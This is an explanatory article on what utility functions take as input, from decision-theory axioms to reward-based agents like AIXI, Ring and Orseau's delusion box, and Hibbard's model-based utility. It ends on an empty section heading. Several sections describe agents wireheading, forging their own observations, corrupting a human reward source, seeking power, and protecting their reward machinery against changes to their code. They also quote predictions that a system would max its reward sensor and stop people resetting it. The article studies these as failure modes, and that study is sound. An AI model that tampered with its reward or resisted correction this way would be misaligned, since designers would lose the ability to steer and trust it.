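# What values are about: the levels of description over which human values and utility functions are defined

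## What a utility function takes as its input

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. The agent is usually a person but may be any entity that deliberates and acts. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use utility functions to describe what people want, to work out what someone with given wants and beliefs should choose, and to specify the goals of artificial agents. The set of things a utility function takes as input is called its domain. The domain could consist of the agent's experiences, its actions, the goods it owns, or complete states of the world, most of which the agent will never see.

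Choosing a utility function's domain means taking a position on what values are about. A mother who wants her son to be safe appears to want something about her son. On the observation-grounded account, an agent's values are, or must be, defined over what the agent perceives or experiences, so the mother wants the sight of him at the door, or her own relief. In ordinary life the two descriptions lead to much the same behaviour, but they lead to different behaviour when someone can change the appearances without changing the facts.

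### Why the axioms leave the domain open

The usual way to build a utility function starts from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with a finite set S of options and two axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. If the agent's preferences satisfy both axioms, some function u with domain S reproduces their ordering.

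That function carries only the order. To measure how much better one option is than another, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) added lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok somewhere between. Offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she likes it exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 3/4. Two further axioms make the method work in general. By Continuity, some lottery between a better and a worse outcome always matches an outcome that lies between them. By Independence, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some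 function u exists such that the agent ranks every lottery L by its expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ),

where pₖ is the chance of outcome Oₖ. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

The theorem holds for any finite set of outcomes. The axioms constrain how preferences fit together, but not what an outcome can be. O₁ could be a week in Cardiff, the experience of a week in Cardiff (which a vivid enough dream would also supply), or the act of boarding the train. So the axioms alone don't establish that agents value experiences, or that they value states of the world.

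The domain still makes a practical difference, because the same choice can count as rational on one domain and irrational on another. Schwarz gives an example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Emily cannot decide between a red mug and a blue mug and picks the red one more or less at random. She then declines an offer of £1 to swap. If her utility function takes only material goods as input, no assignment of utilities fits what she did. If the mugs had equal utility, she should have taken the pound, and if the red one had higher utility, she should not have been undecided in the shop. If the domain also distinguishes giving up a mug she owns from never having had it, her behaviour maximises utility.

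An outcome can include almost any feature, even the fact that the agent lied to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the resulting worry that any pattern of choice can be made consistent by suitably redescribing the outcomes, so that the theory rules nothing out. Some decision theorists respond by restricting the features that outcomes may have, either to keep the description of the agent simple or because some distinctions are not reasonable to care about. Others accept the point and treat the theory as a way of organising what we know about a person's beliefs and desires. Either way, something besides the axioms has to determine what the utility function takes as its input. The two best-known general frameworks differ on this. Leonard Savage assigned utility to outcomes, which he kept separate from the states of the world that agents are uncertain about, while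 Richard Jeffrey assigned it to propositions of every kind.

### What values are about, and the evidence for it

Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often the balance of pleasure over pain. Schwarz follows the modern usage, in which the utility of an outcome measures how much the agent wants it to happen, whatever the reason. He holds that what people desire are possible states of the world, even when they say they want a thing. For example, a person who wants tea wants to drink it, and would not be satisfied by a certificate saying she owns a cup of tea locked in a safe.

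Schwarz also separates basic desires from derived ones. A person wants a hammer because she wants to hang a picture and believes a hammer will help, so her desire for the hammer changes when that belief does. In one of his exercises, someone wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it when she hears that Bob will be there, and wants it again when she hears there will be free beer. Her basic desires may have stayed the same while the news changed what she expected the party to be like.

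Evidence therefore has a separate role in the theory from value. Suppose a friend who lives far away is either well or ill, with even odds, and your utility is 1 if she is well and 0 if she is ill. Your expected utility is 0.5. A letter is on its way that says whether she is well, and it is correct with probability 0.8. The probability that she is well and the letter says so is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability that she is ill but the letter says she is well is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If you read that she is well, you should therefore believe it with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and your expected utility rises to 0.8. The letter changes the probability you assign to her being well but leaves your utility function the same, because that function depends only on her health.

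If you know of your friend only through letters, it does not follow that letters are what you care about. That inference confuses a fact with the evidence for it, and the observation-grounded account has better arguments. Another of Schwarz's exercises concerns someone whose only basic desire is that a certain person in India be happy. Her utility function, restricted to what she ultimately cares about, has two entries, one for the worlds where that person is happy and one for the worlds where that person is not. Neither entry refers to her own senses, feelings or actions.

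Suppose that before the letter arrives, you can either send medicine, which raises the chance that your friend is well from 0.5 to 0.9, or pay the postman to deliver a cheerful letter whatever the truth, which leaves that chance at 0.5. Which you should choose depends on what your utility function takes as its input.

### Four kinds of variable

Xu and Hubinger's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* provides an orderly way to list the candidate inputs. It draws a boundary between agent and environment and sorts everything into four kinds of variable: environment states, observations, internal states and actions. An observation is what reaches the agent through its senses or sensors at a given time. Internal states are on the agent's side of the boundary and include its memories and beliefs.

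Four maps connect the variables in a loop. The agent picks an action based on its internal state (the map *decide*). The action changes the environment, possibly with some randomness (*execute*). The new environment state produces an observation (*observe*), and the observation changes the internal state (*orient*), from which the agent picks its next action. In the example, your friend's health is part of the environment state, the words you read are an observation, your belief and your relief are internal states, and posting the medicine is an action.

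Xu and Hubinger then classify agents by the kind of variable their utility function scores. Each agent maximises the expected sum of these scores over time.

| Type of utility function | An example from Xu and Hubinger | What it would score in the letter example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment-based | a machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe | your friend's health |
| Observation-based | a game-playing program that values the sight of a high score | the words you read |
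| Internal-based | a "happiness bot" that cares only about being happy | your relief |
| Action-based | a "twitch-bot" that cares only about twitching | the act of sending medicine |

The paperclip machine has contact with the world only through a computer. Its observations are the possible images on a 1080 by 1920 monitor, and its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements. Its utility function counts the paperclips in the environment. The images on the monitor provide evidence about that count, but they are not an input to the function.

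A utility function can also take several kinds of variable at once. Xu and Hubinger describe a person who wants the best overall consequences but refuses to do certain things to get them, and so scores both environment states and actions. Four kinds of variable give fifteen non-empty combinations, and most people's utility functions probably take one of the larger ones.

Observation-based and environment-based utility functions coincide when each environment state produces its own distinct observation, as when a chess program sees the whole board, because a score for observations is then also a score for states. Even when the types differ, an agent's behaviour seldom shows which one it has. Xu and Hubinger imagine Alice, who cares about the world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual-reality simulation. We could still describe her as observation-based by supposing that she gives a huge negative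 score to the observation of entering the simulation. That description fits everything she does, but it needs a special rule for a case that the environment-based description already covers. Xu and Hubinger therefore treat the type as a fact about how the agent works inside, and use the simplest description when only behaviour is available.

The boundary between agent and environment is an idealisation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that traditional models treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment and able to act on it from outside. Real agents are part of the world, so a complete state of the world includes the light on your retina and the state of your brain. A utility function over complete states can therefore give weight to experience, or even to experience alone. The observation-grounded account adds the restriction that two worlds must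 get the same utility if they give the agent the same experiences.

### Levels of description

"She is well" is a coarse statement. A doctor could replace it with blood pressure and oxygen levels, and a physicist could, in principle, replace it with the positions of particles. Each of these vocabularies is a level of description. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) formalizes the relation between levels using two sets of possible worlds. The coarse set V has one world in which Amy has a sandwich for lunch and another in which she has spaghetti. The finer set W also distinguishes a sandwich eaten in red socks from one eaten in yellow socks. A function p maps each world in W to its less detailed version in V, so both sandwich worlds in W map to the single sandwich world in V.

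Because p is a function, it maps each fine world to exactly one coarse world, so the fine facts determine the coarse ones. If two worlds agree on every particle, they must also agree on whether your friend is well. Health is a pattern in the list of particle positions, with no entry of its own, and p identifies that pattern.

If v is a utility function over coarse worlds, then v(p(w)) is a utility function over fine worlds that expresses the same preferences. Someone who believes that the world consists only of particles and fields can therefore consistently value a friend's health. Her utility function takes arrangements of particles as input, and its value varies only with health. A utility function over fine worlds cannot always be converted into one over coarse worlds. If a person cares about the colour of Amy's socks, no function on V can express her preferences, because V has only one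 sandwich world where her preferences distinguish two.

The function p also partitions W, meaning that it divides W into non-overlapping cells, one for each coarse world. Schwarz uses a partition to describe what an agent ultimately cares about. If your only basic desires are to be free from pain and to be admired, the partition has four cells (pain or no pain, admired or not), and you are indifferent between worlds in the same cell.

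A description can be too coarse for the decision at hand. Savage called a simplified decision problem a small world and asked what guarantees that the best act in it would remain best in a larger, more detailed one. Suppose that the medicine cures your friend but leaves her deaf. A description that distinguishes only "well" from "ill" may group that outcome with a full recovery, and then the calculation cannot take her hearing loss into account. People cannot simply switch to the finest level of description either. Xu and Hubinger note of their paperclip machine that many of the functions involved are infeasible to compute over all the ways the universe could be, and that an agent would have to approximate them with abstractions, much as people do.

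A description's level of detail is separate from the kind of variable it describes. Observations, too, can be described at different levels. For example, a letter can be described as a pattern of ink, a string of words or a piece of good news.

### Perceiving a thing and being able to change it

People arguing about value sometimes confuse whether an agent can perceive a variable with whether the variable is manipulable, meaning that the agent's actions can change its value or at least the probabilities of its values. Perception depends on the map from environment to observation, and manipulability depends on the map from action to environment. Knowing whether a variable has one property therefore doesn't tell you whether it has the other, and there are everyday examples of all four combinations.

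| | You can perceive it | You cannot perceive it |
|---|---|---|
| You can change it | whether the lamp on your desk is on | whether your anonymous gift feeds a family abroad |
| You cannot change it | the phase of the moon | what your great-grandmother dreamt on her wedding night |

Control engineers use the same grid when they divide a linear system into parts by whether the inputs can affect them and whether they can be inferred from the outputs.

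The cell with the lamp is empty under the strict definitions in Garrabrant (2020), a set of slides also titled *Cartesian Frames*. A fact is controllable if the agent has one option that guarantees it and another that prevents it, whatever the environment is like. A fact is observable if, for any two options, the agent also has the option of following the first if the fact holds and the second if it does not. For someone who knows the weather before leaving home, rain is observable because she can choose to carry an umbrella only when it rains, and carrying the umbrella is controllable.

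No fact can be both observable and controllable. If one were, the agent could adopt the policy "prevent it if it holds, bring it about if it does not". The fact would then hold exactly when it did not hold, which is a contradiction, so a fact the agent controls cannot also be observable. The definitions leave out time, so a lamp's state now and its state in a minute have to be treated as different facts. You can see the first and control the second.

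The definitions also set a strict standard for control. When Garrabrant adds a possible environment in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born, nothing remains controllable, because no option can guarantee that anyone carries an umbrella. By that standard you have no control over your friend's health either, since medicine only raises her chances to 0.9. Her health is still manipulable in the table's looser sense, which is the sense that matters when someone decides what to do. You can guarantee the cheerful letter by paying the postman, but you cannot read it when you pay him, and by the time you can read it, you can no longer influence what it says.

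## Utility defined over observations

Suppose you do care about the letters themselves, and a cheerful letter scores 1 and any other letter scores 0. To choose between the medicine and the postman, you need to know how likely each is to end in a cheerful letter. Researchers who study idealised artificial agents have a general procedure for such choices, which handles any number of steps and works even for an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment. The procedure goes wrong when the agent can tamper with what it observes.

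### From histories to actions

Hibbard (2012) sets out a standard form of the procedure in *Model-based Utility Functions*. At each time step, the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. A history h is the full sequence of actions and observations so far, (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ).

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could model one. Such a program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. The agent gives each program q a prior probability ρ(q), its degree of belief that q is a true model of the environment. As the history grows, the agent discards every program that would have output different observations. The prior probability of the history, ρ(h), is the sum of the prior probabilities of the programs that remain. The probability that observation o comes next after history h and action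 a, written ρ(o | ha), is the share of ρ(h) that comes from programs that output o.

The utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1. A discount function w makes later steps count for less. For example, if each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, utility ten steps ahead counts for about a third of utility now. Two equations then define value:

vₜ(h) = w(|h| − t) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

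vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

Here t is the time at which the agent is deciding, and |h| is the number of steps in h. The first equation defines the value of a history as its discounted utility plus the value of the best action that could follow it. The second defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Each equation uses the value defined by the other, so the calculation covers every possible future, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The environment affects the result only through the observations it is likely to produce.

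The letter example needs only one step of this calculation. If you send the medicine, your friend is well with probability 0.9, and the letter is correct with probability 0.8. You will read cheerful news if she is well and the letter is correct, or if she is ill and the letter is wrong, so the probability of cheerful news is (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74. If you pay the postman, you will certainly read cheerful news.

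| | Value if you care about letters | Value if you care about her health |
|---|---|---|
| Send the medicine | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Pay the postman for a cheerful letter | 1 | 0.5 |

So an agent that values cheerful letters pays the postman to forge one. Better evidence would not change its choice, because even if honest letters were always correct, the medicine would score 0.9 and the forgery would still score 1.

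People define utility over observations anyway for mostly practical reasons. Someone designing an agent that will learn about its environment can list the agent's possible observations in advance, but not what its world model will contain. A utility function that mentions a particular friend would have nothing in the model to refer to until the agent learned that she exists.

### Reward and AIXI

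In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards, each observation includes a reward r. The agent's utility is the reward in its latest observation: u(h) = rₜ. Everything else it observes matters only as evidence about future rewards.

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI uses the value equations above with the prior ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of the program in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. If only two programs fit the history, one 100 bits long and the other 103, the shorter one has eight times the weight, and AIXI assigns probability 8/9 to the shorter program's prediction. Hutter showed that AIXI maximises the expected value of its future history. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it to study what an agent with unlimited computing power would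 do. Demski and Garrabrant use it as their model of an agent that stands outside its environment.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of an agent's reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that attempts to derive such a result from axioms about preference typically assume that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. That assumption doesn't hold for AIXI, which has to cope with almost any environment. Hibbard adds that a reward signal already supplies a great deal of knowledge about the environment, since it has to indicate accurately what the agent should do.

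Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories, and they prove that a best policy then exists. Continuity means that a long enough opening stretch of any history determines its utility as precisely as you like. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose a button gives a reward only the first time the agent presses it, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if that happens at step t. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. With no discounting, the agent always does better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever, so no policy is best. The utility function here is not continuous, because the history in which the agent never presses has utility 0, while histories that match it for a million steps can have utility of almost 1.

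An agent that values observations must also assign a value to those observations ending. Some of the programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can sum to less than 1. Many researchers treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and they examine a rule that values each policy by its worst case.

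The choice between the two readings can change which action is best. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action earns a reward of 1, while a risky action earns 2 but carries a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t), so always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risk has a 2^(−t) chance of collecting the reward at step t. If the end means death, this policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, and the agent should play safe. On the ignorance reading, the worst that can happen after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. That raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3, so the agent should take the risk. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings agree and both reproduce the standard value formula.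 Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

### The delusion box

The postman is a simple case of the "delusion box" that Ring and Orseau describe in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They divide the environment into an inner environment and the box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. The inner environment outputs an observation, the box applies some function to it, and the agent receives the result. Every action has two parts, one that acts on the inner environment and one that reprograms the box. At the start the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything.

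The box stands for any way an agent in the real world might alter its own input, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. Hibbard describes it as a formal version of wireheading, a term from experiments in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

Ring and Orseau consider four agents that use the same value equations and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future.

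| Agent | What scores highly | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | a high reward in the latest observation | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | a correct prediction of the next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
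| Knowledge-seeking | observations that rule out many possible environments | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent only needs to overwrite its reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a drug user who can still reason. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the inner environment.

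The knowledge-seeking agent is an exception, even though its utility function also takes histories as input. Its utility is −ρ(h), so it prefers histories it thought improbable, which eliminate more of the programs it was considering. It gains little from the box because it wrote the program the box runs and would find little surprising in the output. The agent could confirm from the output that a box exists but would learn nothing about the inner environment. An agent whose utility depends on observations therefore need not deceive itself; the danger arises when it can manufacture the observations that score highly.

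Ring and Orseau argue for this exception where the agent already knows its true environment, and they only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Hibbard notes that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialised utility function, whereas designers want agents that pursue many other aims without deluding themselves.

### How likely the box has to be

An agent may not be sure that it has a delusion box. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. For the reinforcement-learning agent, trying to use the box is worth at least P, because if the box exists the agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step. If it leaves the box alone, it gets r when the box exists and at most 1 when it does not, so this option is worth at most rP + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better whenever

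P > rP + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.6, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At P = 0.8, using the box is worth at least 0.8 and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.68. An agent that already earns 0.9 honestly has less to gain and may not use the box until P exceeds 0.91.

These thresholds are upper limits because the calculation assumes the honest agent earns a perfect reward of 1 whenever there is no box. If honesty would instead earn the agent 0.6 whether or not a box exists, the agent tries to use the box once P exceeds 0.6, even if a failed attempt earns nothing.

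The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy its goal takes 3 steps to fake, and reaching the goal honestly takes 10, then faking is worth at least P × 2^(−3) and reaching the goal honestly is worth at most 2^(−10). The agent therefore fakes the observations once P exceeds 2^(−7), which is less than 1%.

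Ring and Orseau count the prediction-seeking agent's errors. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the probability the agent had assigned to possible environments, so an agent that gave its true environment a prior of 2^(−100) could make about 100 errors before identifying it. The agent needs fewer errors to conclude that some box exists, because every environment with a box adds to the probability of that hypothesis. It can then have the box feed it a predictable sequence and avoid the remaining errors.

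Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", which Hibbard remarks are not complete proofs, though they look formal. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored its environment enough to make P as high as needed. Still, the inequality for the reinforcement-learning agent is simple algebra, and Hibbard points out that the reasoning does not depend on AIXI's particular prior. Rejecting the conclusion requires denying that real agents choose by these equations, that their utility depends only on the observed reward, or that they will ever have such control over their input.

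Ring and Orseau then drop the assumption that the agent is immortal and let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code either stays intact or turns into a "simpleton" program that always sets the reward to 0. An agent with the box can keep its reward at 1 for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so a reward maximiser has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to survive. An agent that has stopped caring about rewards from the inner environment may still act forcefully on that environment to protect the machinery that keeps its reward at 1.

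### The signal and the designer's aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a similar worry about AIXI before the delusion box was introduced. According to the discussion site LessWrong (2020), he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) makes the argument about reinforcement learning in general. A designer wants some result in the world and rewards the agent when that result seems to have happened. But the agent maximises expected reward, which is not a human goal, so it produces the result only while doing so is the best way to get the reward. In the letter example, someone who wants your friend to recover might reward you for each cheerful letter. That works as long as medicine is your best way of getting a cheerful letter, and fails when you meet a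 postman who takes bribes. Dewey concludes that powerful agents built on reinforcement learning will often pursue goals that conflict with people's.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* predicts that sufficiently powerful reinforcement-learning systems are likely to act against human interests, even if competent, well-meaning operators give the right rewards at the right times. Wyeth and Hutter, citing related work, say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards those creators chose. They give this as a reason to study agents with other utility functions.

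An agent can also get the observations it wants by changing the person who reports them, without touching its own senses. If your friend writes the letters herself, you could give her a drug that makes her feel wonderful while she is still ill, and the letter would reach you exactly as she wrote it. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator and treats it as a separate problem. He proposes to avoid it by judging outcomes at one time from the point of view of people at another, which here could mean asking what your friend would have said before she took the drug.

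Dewey's own solution is an agent he calls a value learner, which starts out uncertain about which utility function it should maximise. Its designers specify what counts as evidence about the right function. The agent could then treat a cheerful letter as evidence about what is worth bringing about, rather than as its goal. The difficulty is then in specifying the evidence correctly, because an agent that takes the wrong things as evidence will learn the wrong utility function.

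How far this applies to real systems is disputed. *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* quotes a prediction that a capable enough system would set its own reward sensor to the maximum and stop people from changing it back. On that view, the behaviour might appear only in a sophisticated system with plenty of real-world data, so the system could look safe in testing. The essay replies that nobody has good grounds for extrapolating reinforcement learning to superintelligent machines. The inequality also covers only systems built to choose actions by predicting rewards, not all systems trained with rewards. A trained system might instead have picked up other aims that happened to earn reward during training, in which case those aims would determine whether it used a delusion box.

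*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a passage in which David Silver and Richard Sutton discuss agents that would each take one measurable signal from the environment as their reward. They suggest that pursuing even one such signal very effectively might be enough to produce broad intelligence, but grant that this does not, on the face of it, give people an AI they can steer towards whatever behaviour they want.

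### Histories also record actions

Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's results concern utility functions that depend only on observations. A history also contains the agent's actions, and paying the postman is an action. You could therefore score a cheerful letter 1 only if the history contains no payment to the postman. Forgery then scores 0 and the medicine still scores 0.74, so you send the medicine.

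This repair covers only one method of cheating. If you could also forge the letter yourself or drug your friend, histories in which you did so would still score 1 until someone added them to the list. A designer would have to think of every way of producing a false letter before the agent did.

Scoring complete histories also brings back the worry that any behaviour can look rational if outcomes are described in enough detail. If every history in which the agent follows some fixed policy scores 1 and the rest score 0, that policy maximises utility, however odd it is. Restricting utility to observations makes the forged letter as good as the honest one. Hibbard's alternative includes actions and uses the whole history to estimate how your friend is, so you learn nothing about her from a forged letter you paid the postman for.

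## Utility defined over things inferred from observations

Hibbard explains his proposal with a story about his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He cares whether his dogs are happy, and he used his mental model of them to judge that they were reasonably happy. He suggests that an artificial agent could similarly learn a model of its environment from its history and compute utility from the states of that model.

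A latent variable is a quantity that an agent infers from its observations but never observes directly. The dogs' mood in Hibbard's model is one example, and your friend's health in your own model is another.

### From a history to a model, and from the model to a utility

In Hibbard's version, the candidate models are programs that can make random choices, so each program q gives the agent's history h some probability P(h | q). The agent picks the single program that explains its history best:

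λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q)

As before, the prior ρ(q) favours shorter programs. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that outputs 1 half the time gives it 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. These probabilities are almost equal, so which program is more likely depends mostly on the prior. After 300 observations in the same proportions, the first program would make the history about eleven times as probable as the second would, so the first would be more likely unless its prior were much lower.

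The chosen program, q₀, has internal states that the agent cannot see. Several sequences of internal states, z, usually fit the same history, so the agent averages over them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

Here u_q₀ is the utility function the designer cares about, which can refer to the model's hidden states. If it depends on a single true-or-false variable, the sum has two terms. For your friend's health, u(h) = P(well | h) × 1 + P(ill | h) × 0, which is the probability that she is well given the history. The agent then chooses its actions with the same value equations as an agent that values observations.

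### Why the estimate must include the agent's actions

Suppose you estimate your friend's health from the letter alone. As calculated earlier, an untreated friend who sends a cheerful letter is well with probability 0.8, and by the same reasoning one who sends a gloomy letter is well with probability 0.2. If you send the medicine, the letter will be cheerful with probability 0.74, so you expect a score of (0.74 × 0.8) + (0.26 × 0.2) = 0.644. If you pay the postman to forge a cheerful letter, you are certain to score 0.8. You therefore pay for the forgery, even though your utility function now refers to her health.

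The result changes if you also take your own action into account when you estimate her health. After you send the medicine, the probability that she is well is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, if the letter is cheerful, and 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, if it is gloomy. Weighted by how likely each letter is, these average 0.9. After you pay the postman, the letter gives no evidence about her health, so your estimate stays at 0.5.

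| | Estimate from the letter alone | Estimate from the letter and your action |
|---|---|---|
| Send the medicine | 0.644 | 0.9 |
| Pay the postman for a cheerful letter | 0.80 | 0.5 |

Before any letter arrives, the chance that the medicine leaves her well is also 0.9. The two numbers match because the average of the estimates you might hold later equals the estimate you hold now, provided you use all of your information correctly. You therefore cannot expect any letter to raise your score. The estimate from the letter alone breaks this rule, because a bribe raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 without helping your friend. Hibbard similarly notes that if the utility of a history did not depend on his agents' actions, the agents could not take into account that some actions stop them from observing the environment.

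### A variable the agent never observes

Hibbard tests his proposal on an environment made of three switches, s, r and v, each on or off. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is on if exactly one of r and v was on, and off otherwise, but with probability 0.01 this is reversed. The agent sees s and v but not r. It can also press a button that replaces what it sees with values it chooses, which gives it a small delusion box. At each step, the agent guesses the value of r and scores 1 if it is right.

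The agent begins by spending a training period learning how the environment works. As long as it leaves its senses alone, the pair (s, v) usually repeats a cycle of seven:

on-off, off-off, on-on, on-off, on-on, off-on, off-on

The pair on-off occurs twice in the cycle, followed the first time by off-off and the second time by on-on, so something the agent cannot see must differ between the two occasions. The cycle also usually keeps its place while the agent feeds itself false values, so the environment must store the cycle's position outside the agent's observations. Hibbard argues that the shortest model to fit all this has a third switch. He also wrote a short program to check 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

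The agent starts without a model, so the designer cannot refer to r by name. Hibbard instead describes r as the environment variable that the agent's observations do not show, and the agent should match that variable. Once the agent has learned its model, it can use this description to identify r.

An agent that keeps watching can guess correctly every time, because r always equals the value s had one step earlier. The agent doesn't press the button, because it would then have to work out r from old observations. Each step would bring another 1% chance of an irregular change it couldn't see, and its average score would drift down towards 0.5, the score for guessing at random.

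In Hibbard's second example, the agent does observe the variable it values. A sensor shows the position of a switch, which can change at random only once every four steps, and the agent has to predict the next position. While it watches the sensor, it can be sure of three predictions in four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it overrides the sensor, it averages 0.5. The agent can also learn that the switch is distinct from the sensor reading. When it overrides the reading for a step or two and then stops, the reading returns to its earlier value, so something other than the sensor must have stored that value, and the utility function is defined over what was stored.

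Hibbard concludes that these agents avoid deluding themselves because they need accurate estimates, and so have to keep observing. In both examples, though, the score depends on a guess that the agent makes using its estimate. In the letter example, you have nothing left to decide once the letter arrives, so after sending the medicine you would lose nothing by also getting a cheerful letter from the postman, if he charged nothing for it. Valuing her health removes your motive for deceiving yourself, but it gives you a reason to stay informed only if you can use the information. Hibbard notes a similar limit, which is that an agent with an accurate model has no further need to observe an environment without randomness.

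He also acknowledges that he has two examples and no proof about a broad class of agents. He does prove, more narrowly, that an agent able to rewrite its own program will keep its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement and nothing in its environment can read or alter its program.

### Matching a description to the learned model

Hibbard's method requires the designer to know something about the environment in advance. For chess, the designer knows everything and can write the utility function in terms of a ready-made model. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write a utility function of this kind. The physical world falls between these extremes. A designer can expect it to contain people, businesses and crops, and can describe a particular person with a name, an address and some photographs. The agent then has to find the part of its learned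 model that fits the description.

A utility function that scores 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health in its model of the world. This can fail because nothing in the model fits, or because several things do. The switch example would have had no clear answer if two of the switches had been hidden. An agent that finds no clear match might fail, or it might keep learning in case one turns up. Hibbard suspects that people similarly learn a model of the world first and then attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers. He adds that these attachments may change as the model grows.

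He assumes that the utility function comes with an algorithm for the matching and cites research on recognising people and objects, but he does not explain how to do it. The proposal therefore removes the motive for tampering with observations but creates the new problem of making sure that the agent has attached its utility function to the right part of its model.

### When a utility over histories gives the same choices

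For an agent whose model never changes, a utility function over histories can reproduce any utility function over latent variables. Let v(z) be the utility of the hidden states z, and give each history the average utility of the hidden states that might lie behind it:

U(h) = Σ_z P(z | h) · v(z)

Now take any policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Its expected score under U is

Σ_h P(h | π) · U(h) = Σ_h Σ_z P(h | π) · P(z | h) · v(z) = Σ_z P(z | π) · v(z),

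which is its expected score under v. The two functions therefore rank all policies identically. The derivation needs histories that include actions. If h contained only observations, the probability of z given h would depend on the policy as well, and U would make the mistake in the left-hand column of the table.

This supports the observation-grounded account less than it might seem to, because U has the agent's whole model built into it. Suppose that your neighbour sometimes writes to you on your friend's behalf, and that you consider his letters as reliable as hers. On that model, sending the medicine and then getting a cheerful letter from him scores 0.97. You then learn that he always reports good news. If you value your friend's health, the score for that history falls to 0.9, because his letters are no longer evidence about her health. But if you value the histories themselves, with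 their scores fixed in advance, that history still scores 0.97, and you now have a sure way to get it. Histories with an honest letter would average only 0.9, so you ask the neighbour to write.

You could avoid this by starting with a prior that allowed for a neighbour who always sends good news. What you learned about him would then be part of the history, and U would already score such histories correctly. The equivalence holds for an agent with a fixed prior over many models, as long as the prior includes everything the agent might come to believe.

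### Tampering with the input to a reward function

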